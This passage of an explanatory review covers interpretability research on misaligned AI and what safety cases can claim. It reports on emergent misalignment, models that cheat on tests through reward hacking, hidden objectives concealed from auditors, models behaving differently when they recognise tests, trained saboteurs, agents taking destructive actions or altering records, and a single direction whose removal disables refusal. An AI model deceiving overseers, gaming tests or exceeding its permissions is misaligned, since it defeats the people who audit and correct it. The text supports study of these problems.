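*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The original model processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions for each of four subjects, including code. The directions for different subjects overlapped more than 600 times as much as random directions would.

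Nadaf then deleted the shared directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, depending on how strongly they were added. Emergent misalignment can therefore be turned on or off in this model, at least if the experimenter intervenes early enough.

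Removing the disposition after training was much harder. When Nadaf deleted the directions while a misaligned model was writing its answers, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights failed. After one of them, a push along the same directions brought the misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit, and about 97 percent of the pattern had re-formed. Nadaf notes that all three edits relied on similar assumptions about where the weights store the disposition, so a different edit might work.

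Deleting the directions during training prevented the disposition, but it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the very subject it was training on. Losing that skill is harmless in itself, though the deletion may have made the model unable to represent any bad character. If so, the model might also become worse at writing villains or predicting what a fraudster will do. Nadaf did not test this.

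*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" appeared in the activations of the open model OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and that these early directions could still steer the finished chat model. A model needs some representation of evil to follow a novel, so an auditor who finds such a direction has not yet shown that the model is disposed to act on it.

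### Where the shared direction fails

The very similar directions all came from training on advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models trained on different kinds of data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

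Li and colleagues then tested a model trained on bad medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Deleting its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but deleting the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. So an auditor who finds a misalignment direction in one model and deletes it from another could make the second model more dangerous.

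This can be reconciled with Nadaf's results. Nadaf also found nearly the same direction in three misaligned models, but all three had trained on advice. The directions that also covered code came from the original model's response to different system prompts, not from misaligned models.

The misbehavior is also less uniform than a complete change of character would make it. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues measured how far the activations for each of 822 prompts were from those for the training data. After training, the closer prompts tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The misalignment rate of Nadaf's model varied by question, from zero on some to nearly half on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What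 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before the narrow training could predict how misaligned the later answers would be.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code twice each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. By the time misalignment appeared, the models had on average acquired 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code. Stopping training early could therefore often prevent the broad disposition and keep most of the narrow skill.

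The two were harder to separate after medical training. This fits Nadaf's result, because giving reckless advice is closer to being a reckless character than writing a flawed database query is.

Repairs by further training may be less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly fast repairs in its own experiments, but attributes them largely to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

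### Misalignment from learned cheating

These experiments used deliberately harmful training data. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can also arise from reward hacking. This could more easily happen by accident, because developers may not notice that a task rewards cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems whose tests contain wrong answers, so an honest solution fails. A model can still pass by ending the program before the tests run or by returning the answers the tests expect. The researchers also trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behavior. If a model becomes misaligned because of what cheating implies about its character, these documents should have prevented the misalignment, but they did not. The model may have absorbed their message only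 superficially, as the paper's title suggests.

Wang and colleagues found a subtler effect in a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. It gave no malicious answers in their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active. A feature discovered in one kind of misaligned model was therefore a partial warning sign of another kind, although its increased activity does not show that it caused the deception.

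### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these cases, researchers knew which behavior they were looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a disposition without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They used training documents that described 52 of these flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

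Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. One team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features. Nanda says that a member of this team in New York found the objective before teammates on the Pacific coast had started work. This showed that internal features can help an auditor find an unknown objective, but not that the model stored the objective in one place.

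Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. One feature was active when the model used needless decimal places, recommended movies or urged people to vote, each of which exploited a different flaw. It was also active on the documents that described the flaws. This suggests that the model had learned something common to all these behaviors. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an alarm based on it would go off in many ordinary conversations. The researchers were unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditing team to the objective.

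How a behavior is planted also affects how easily an auditor can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behavior from documents that described it, others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

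On models that had learned their hidden behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools for examining internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned it from conversations, the rate was about 34 percent with or without such tools. Two models with the same hidden behavior can therefore differ in how much examining their internals helps, depending on how they learned it. The most successful tool overall had the model continue many different pieces of text, without examining its internals. The agent's success rate with that tool was 58.0 percent.

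### Recognizing a test

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognizing tests, though nobody had deliberately trained it to do this. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had recognized that they were evaluations. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference, the model seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so they could look for misbehavior again.

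Recognizing tests isn't harmful in itself, but it can hide a harmful disposition if a model behaves well only when it notices a test. The experiment suggests that researchers can detect this recognition inside the model and at least partly switch it off. However, the direction they subtract may also carry other information. A prompt about a test and a prompt about a real user may also differ in how much seems to be at stake, and subtracting the difference might make a model less careful. The edit would then cause some of the misbehavior that appeared. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help researchers check for this.

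The table scores the six cases. "Open" means that these experiments leave the question unanswered.

| Disposition | Readable | Switchable | Removable | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Open; many features contribute |
| Planted backdoor | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes, but the direction depends on the training data | Yes | Not by the weight edits tried so far | Probably not |
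| Misalignment from cheating | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Hidden objective | Partly | Open | Open | Open; the one known feature has other uses |
| Recognizing tests | Yes | At least partly | Open | Open |

### Dispositions that nobody planted

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained on one narrow behavior, often with thousands of examples. A behavior trained this way may leave a stronger and simpler trace than a disposition that develops gradually alongside many others. The researchers could also usually compare the trained model with the original, which made it easier to see what changed.

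*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some evidence that a planted disposition is easier to find when crude training has also damaged the model. The researchers planted gender or race biases in medical models and had an AI agent look for them. Among the gender-biased models, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about their bias to a tool that reads internals (a correlation of −0.40). But among the race-biased models, those that were more accurate in their own domain revealed more, so a well-made model isn't always harder to audit.

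Unplanned misbehavior can look scattered even from the outside. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all five correctly, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. Averaging hid the evidence against the other two, possibly because the transcripts contained so much other "diffuse, erratic misalignment". Even the two versions without sabotage training misbehaved more than the public Sonnet 4.5. The audit examined only behavior, so it does not show whether these scattered failures had a common internal cause.

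In other cases, the model may not have a dangerous disposition at all. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and concluded that it was just confused. Someone who searched that model for a "self-preservation direction" might still have found one, because a model can represent an idea without being motivated by it.

### What would settle the question

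Anthropic has also collected cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Behavior like this would test localization better than another planted backdoor. Researchers could use half of the incidents to look for a direction in the model's activations that predicts the behavior, then check whether it also predicts the other half, including incidents in different languages and formats. They would then strengthen and delete that direction, and compare the effects with those of doing the same to random directions.

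The case for localization would be much stronger if, in a model that nobody had trained to misbehave, deleting one direction stopped the misbehavior in all these settings but left the model able to write a convincing villain. The misbehavior should also stay away after further training, and bringing it back should take a stronger push than before. These results would still not prove that the disposition has separate machinery, because the deletion might block a signal that many parts produce together.

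If the disposition were diffuse, the direction might stop working when the format changes, or make things worse, as the insecure-code direction did in the medical model. Each deletion might remove only part of the misbehavior, and removing all of it might damage useful abilities. An auditor might still be able to monitor a diffuse disposition, since a probe needs only a reliable signal. The developer would need to establish in the safety case what can be concluded when the monitor finds nothing.

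*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a more specific experiment. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to play various characters and answer questionnaires as the original model did in those roles. If the assistant still became malicious while its portrayals of other characters stayed the same, the harmful shift would be at least partly independent of the model's general ability to represent characters. If the assistant became malicious only when those portrayals also broke down, developers would have little hope of removing the disposition cleanly.

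## What a safety case built on interpretability could claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an AI model is capable of serious harm, its safety case has to support the claim that the model has no disposition to deceive users, sabotage its developers' work or seek power. A negative result from a probe supports this claim only if the probe would probably have detected such a disposition had there been one.

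Auditors could use interpretability to support the claim in two ways. They could show that a single known algorithm makes the model's important decisions and that this algorithm is harmless. Or they could examine all the model's parts and show that none of them is harmful, alone or in combination. The first approach requires a model that runs on a general algorithm, so only the second is available for a heuristic ensemble.

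### Examining every part

Suppose a model has 10,000 parts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and escaping the auditors' notice. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one harmful part has escaped is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. To bring this down to 1 percent, the auditors would have to lower the chance for each part to about one in a million.

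Large models have far more than 10,000 parts. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If a model has a billion parts and the total risk is limited to 1 percent, each part can carry a risk of only one in 100 billion.

Cammarata gives the most hopeful figures for this route, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. But 3 percent of a million parts is still 30,000, and a safety case would have to address them.

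The 63 percent figure could be too high or too low, depending on which of its assumptions fail. Auditors' mistakes are probably not independent, because a tool with a blind spot may miss a whole family of harmful parts. That makes auditors less likely to miss anything, but more likely to miss many parts if they miss one. A single bad heuristic may do no harm if thousands of others outweigh it. On the other hand, auditors who check parts one at a time would miss the kind of deception described in *Deep Deceptiveness*, which comes from a combination of harmless skills. Ten thousand parts form almost 50 million pairs, and a dangerous combination may involve more than two parts.

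The first route avoids this counting, but auditors would still have to show that nothing outside the procedure can override it. For instance, a safety case for the Sokoban network based only on its planning algorithm would leave out whatever the 21 unlabeled channels do.

### Proofs about small transformers

A formal proof can cover the unexplained parts too, because it has to take every weight into account. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers whose only task was to output the largest number in a short list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method and cites two later studies that use it. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that takes in the weights and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good proof gives a minimum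 close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to check.

Running a network on every possible input is one way to prove how accurate it is. If each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. With eight numbers, there are about 281 trillion.

An explanation of how the network works can reduce the checking a proof requires. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A checker could then test the 4,096 pairs of numbers to confirm that the larger one always gets enough extra attention, and the 64 single numbers to confirm that the network copies each one correctly. A proof for a real network is more complicated, but it saves work in the same way.

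Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs about its accuracy. If the minimum accuracy that a proof guarantees is far below the measured accuracy, the explanation behind the proof is probably missing something.

Unexplained noise greatly weakens the guarantee. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over its nearest rival, and 100 unexplained contributions each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they usually change the lead by about 1 point, so the network is almost always right. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 reduce the lead, by 10 points in total, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues say the build-up of such errors is a key obstacle, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

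This obstacle should be worse for a heuristic ensemble. Nikankin and colleagues labeled most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, but their descriptions were only approximate. A proof would have to treat everything those descriptions leave out as possible error.

The method is far from working on a commercial language model. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had only attention heads and lacked the layers of neurons that do much of the computation in larger models. Even for these transformers, the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies to its output by much. Nobody has defined deception or helpfulness precisely enough for a proof, either.

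### What it costs to certify a mechanism

Experiments can support claims about mechanism without a proof. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated how many interventions such a claim requires. Their *certificate* is a rule for deciding when the results are strong enough to assert a claim. It may assert a false claim with a probability of at most α, however long the experiment runs. On average, a certificate that is sure to reach a true claim needs at least

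log(1/α) / *D**

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. *D** is the average amount of evidence that one intervention gives against the closest alternative, meaning the mechanism that would be hardest to tell from the real one among all those that would make the claim false. It assumes that the experimenters choose the most informative interventions.

If α is 0.05 and *D** is 0.01, the minimum is about 300 interventions. Lowering α to one in a million, for greater confidence, raises the minimum only to about 1,400. A closer alternative has a much larger effect. If α stays at 0.05 but *D** is 0.0001, the minimum is about 30,000.

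Suppose a safety case claims that a certain set of attention heads carries the answer to a task on more than 90 percent of prompts. Experimenters can test this by copying those heads' activations from a prompt with a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. If the true rate is 95 percent, they need at least about 180 interventions. If it is 91 percent, they need over 5,000, because 91 percent is hard to distinguish from 90.

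*D** can also be zero, in which case no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes signals straight through. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both networks give exactly the same results, so no number of these tests can show which is which. A different delay may tell them apart, and recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Behavioral tests are therefore not always enough, because two systems can behave identically in a given kind of test and still differ inside, even if nobody trained either of them to deceive.

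### Networks that agree on the answer and differ inside

The differences also appear outside artificial pairs. A study by He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. All ten runs were between 91 and 99 percent accurate. By the 90 percent standard, one attention head was enough to carry the answer in two of the runs. Four runs needed exactly two heads, and three runs needed three. In the last run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

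A mechanism can also change during a single training run while performance stays much the same. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end of training. Meanwhile, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. A developer who certified the mechanism at one checkpoint would have to certify it again after further training, even if the model's test scores had not changed.

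He and colleagues then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and predicted how many interventions it would take to certify. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89 percent of these claims, the number was within the predicted range. An auditor could therefore tell a developer in advance roughly how many interventions such a claim would need.

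These certificates are more reliable than the usual practice of estimating a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and accepting the estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the usual practice with 100 prompts led to its acceptance 38 percent of the time. No such claim received a certificate in 3,600 audits.

### Why a certified circuit is not a safe model

The 220 successes are mostly irrelevant to whether a model is safe, because they support the claim that some set of two heads is enough, which a single example can establish. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every candidate. He and colleagues did this too, but they needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs.

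The claim that a model lacks a dangerous disposition is of the second kind, which takes a lot of work to support. It is also harder to support than anything He and colleagues attempted, because they could list every pair of heads, while nobody can list every mechanism by which a model might deceive people.

Their audit of refusal shows that a certificate can establish a weakness in a model rather than its safety. In five models, they certified with 120 to 200 interventions that removing a single direction stops the model from refusing in more than 90 percent of harmful cases. In a larger sample, the models refused between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4 percent afterward. This is a solid result about mechanism, and it means that anyone who can edit the model's activations can switch the safeguard off.

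A certificate also covers only the kinds of intervention used to produce it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example with networks that respond to a pointer in an image. The experimenters started with 64 candidate explanations and chose image edits that would each eliminate about half of those remaining, so six edits were enough to leave only one. For one network, the remaining explanation was that it reads the pointer by its color, and this correctly predicted the network's answers to every edit within the tested range. But the explanation was wrong about the mechanism. When the experimenters reversed the internal value that was supposed to stand for the pointer, the output did not change, although every candidate predicted that it would.

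The certificate also depends on which prompts were studied. The circuit that finds the unrepeated name in sentences about shops may not be the one the model uses in a legal contract, and the certificate would not show this. Rare misbehavior is also hard to rule out from outputs alone, because doing so takes so many tests. Looking inside the model would help if some internal sign were much more common than the misbehavior, but the auditor would first have to know what sign to look for.

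### From a 2024 sketch to a brain scan

Anthropic considered early on what a safety case based on interpretability might look like. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and level 4 covers models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse outlined three ways to argue that such a model would not sabotage its developers. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, another on AI control (restricting and monitoring a model so that it can't do much damage even if it tries), and the last on the incentives that training gives a model. Grosse wrote that none of the three fully succeeded, and he presented them as hypothetical examples, not company policy.

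Amodei was more ambitious in 2025. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing level 4 models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he worried that powerful AI would arrive first.

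Finding most problems is a weaker standard than showing that a model has none, but it could still be useful. Suppose auditors put the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 10 percent, and a scan detects 90 percent of hidden goals and never gives a false alarm. A clean scan would lower the chance to 1.1 percent. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the scan would have to detect more than 99 percent of hidden goals. Nobody knows the detection rate for goals that arise without anyone planting them, because there is no collection of confirmed cases to test on.

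Nanda argued in 2025 that no current line of research would make safeguards highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people, whether it looks inside a model or only at its behavior. His rough idea of "highly reliable" was a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could get there, and gave several reasons for changing his mind:

- Current tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is really doing to check them against.
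- Besides some clean structure, models seem to have a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases. Nanda guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but was not sure.
- Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence, whereas failing to find one proves little. It is unclear whether an auditor would need to understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent.
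- A sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

One reader disagreed with the point about percentages, arguing that if researchers really understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Nanda accepted this in principle but did not think today's methods provide a strict enough understanding, since a reconstruction can carry over unexplained behavior along with the explained part. Another participant knew of no explanation that captured more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain.

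Nanda objected to treating interpretability as the only path to safety, because critics demanded more rigor from behavioral tests than from interpretability. He did not conclude that interpretability is useless, and he recommended several imperfect layers of defense that fail in different ways. In the scan example, a second method that also catches 90 percent of hidden goals would lower the chance of a hidden goal from 1.1 to about 0.1 percent if its misses are unrelated to the first method's. The second method would add nothing if both miss the same goals.

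The change of priorities that Lindsey described in December 2026 brought Anthropic's interpretability team closer to this position. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Methods that turn a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but a month before the start of Amodei's target year of 2027, Lindsey did not consider these methods reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

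Lindsey's reasons also make interpretability more urgent. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If this continues, a safety case that depends on people reading what a model writes will weaken, so developers may need evidence from inside the model even if it remains imperfect.

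### What developers do with internal evidence

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report its test results. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic used evidence from inside the models mainly to find and explain problems, which requires only one good example. It used such evidence much less to argue that problems were absent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a tool used in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions showed cases in which Claude believed it was in a test without writing this down. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being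 true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods.

The auditors of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, looked for features that influenced the model's actions. An online guide to the card, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a* of the guide, representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. The auditors found no coherent misaligned goals. The guide's *Overview* reports that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from the behavioral audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

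The card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, has a similar finding. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. This helps developers choose a fix. If a model deletes files because it doesn't know it shouldn't, developers can teach it the rule, but that won't help if it already represents the rule and breaks it anyway.

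Internal measurements can also show how far to trust the behavioral tests. In Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent in Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of tasks when it thinks they are real and on 0.1 percent when it thinks they are tests. If it recognizes 43 percent of the tests, the audit will find a rate of about 0.6 percent and understate the real one by more than a third. A safety case could correct for this only if the two rates were measured separately.

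### Arguments that do not wait for full understanding

Anthropic's complete safety arguments draw on much more than a model's internals. In 2025, Anthropic published the result of a pilot, its first attempt at a full case about misalignment in a model already in use, and knew of no such document from another leading developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine ways that Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe. Safety researchers had expected such a case to rest on one of three arguments: that the model is incapable of serious harm, that it is aligned, or that controls would stop it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models.

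A safety case's claims have to be narrow. Three days after publishing a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic revised two sections to clarify that they covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in the model, not all future alignment risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models are very unlikely to have a serious hidden disposition that affects their behavior everywhere. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the way the models were trained, and the results of the alignment assessment. None of the eight main claims is that people understand how the models work inside. The report lists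 its own weak points, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Evidence from models' behavior therefore changed the conclusion, as the view that puts behavior first would predict, although investigators have since used internal evidence to work out why such incidents happened.

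### A claim with a number in it

A more exact claim is already possible for a limited use. Suppose a company wants to use a model as a coding agent. Auditors train copies of the model to attempt sabotage, and a monitor that reads activations catches 90 percent of the attempts. They then run the original model on 5,000 tasks chosen at random from the company's real work, and the monitor flags none of them. The auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that the monitor would flag fewer than 0.06 percent of such tasks and, if the monitor also catches 90 percent of real sabotage, that the model attempts sabotage on fewer than 0.07 percent.

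The weakest assumption is that the monitor would detect sabotage nobody planted as well as it detects planted sabotage. Directions that researchers have tied to bad behavior do not always carry over from one model to another, so auditors would have to test the assumption with several kinds of planted sabotage and, where they exist, with real incidents. The claim would also lapse if the developer updated the model or gave it a new kind of work. If the agent does a million tasks a year, the limit still allows almost 700 attempts, so the company would need people or other programs to review the code.

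This claim doesn't depend on whether the model is a heuristic ensemble or runs a general algorithm, because it comes from a sample of tasks. Knowing the algorithm would help auditors make claims about tasks unlike those in the sample. If they could show that one procedure decides which changes the agent makes to the code, and that nothing bypasses it, they could argue that the agent will behave the same way in a programming language it has never been tested on. If the agent were a heuristic ensemble, they would have to test it on a new sample of tasks in that language.
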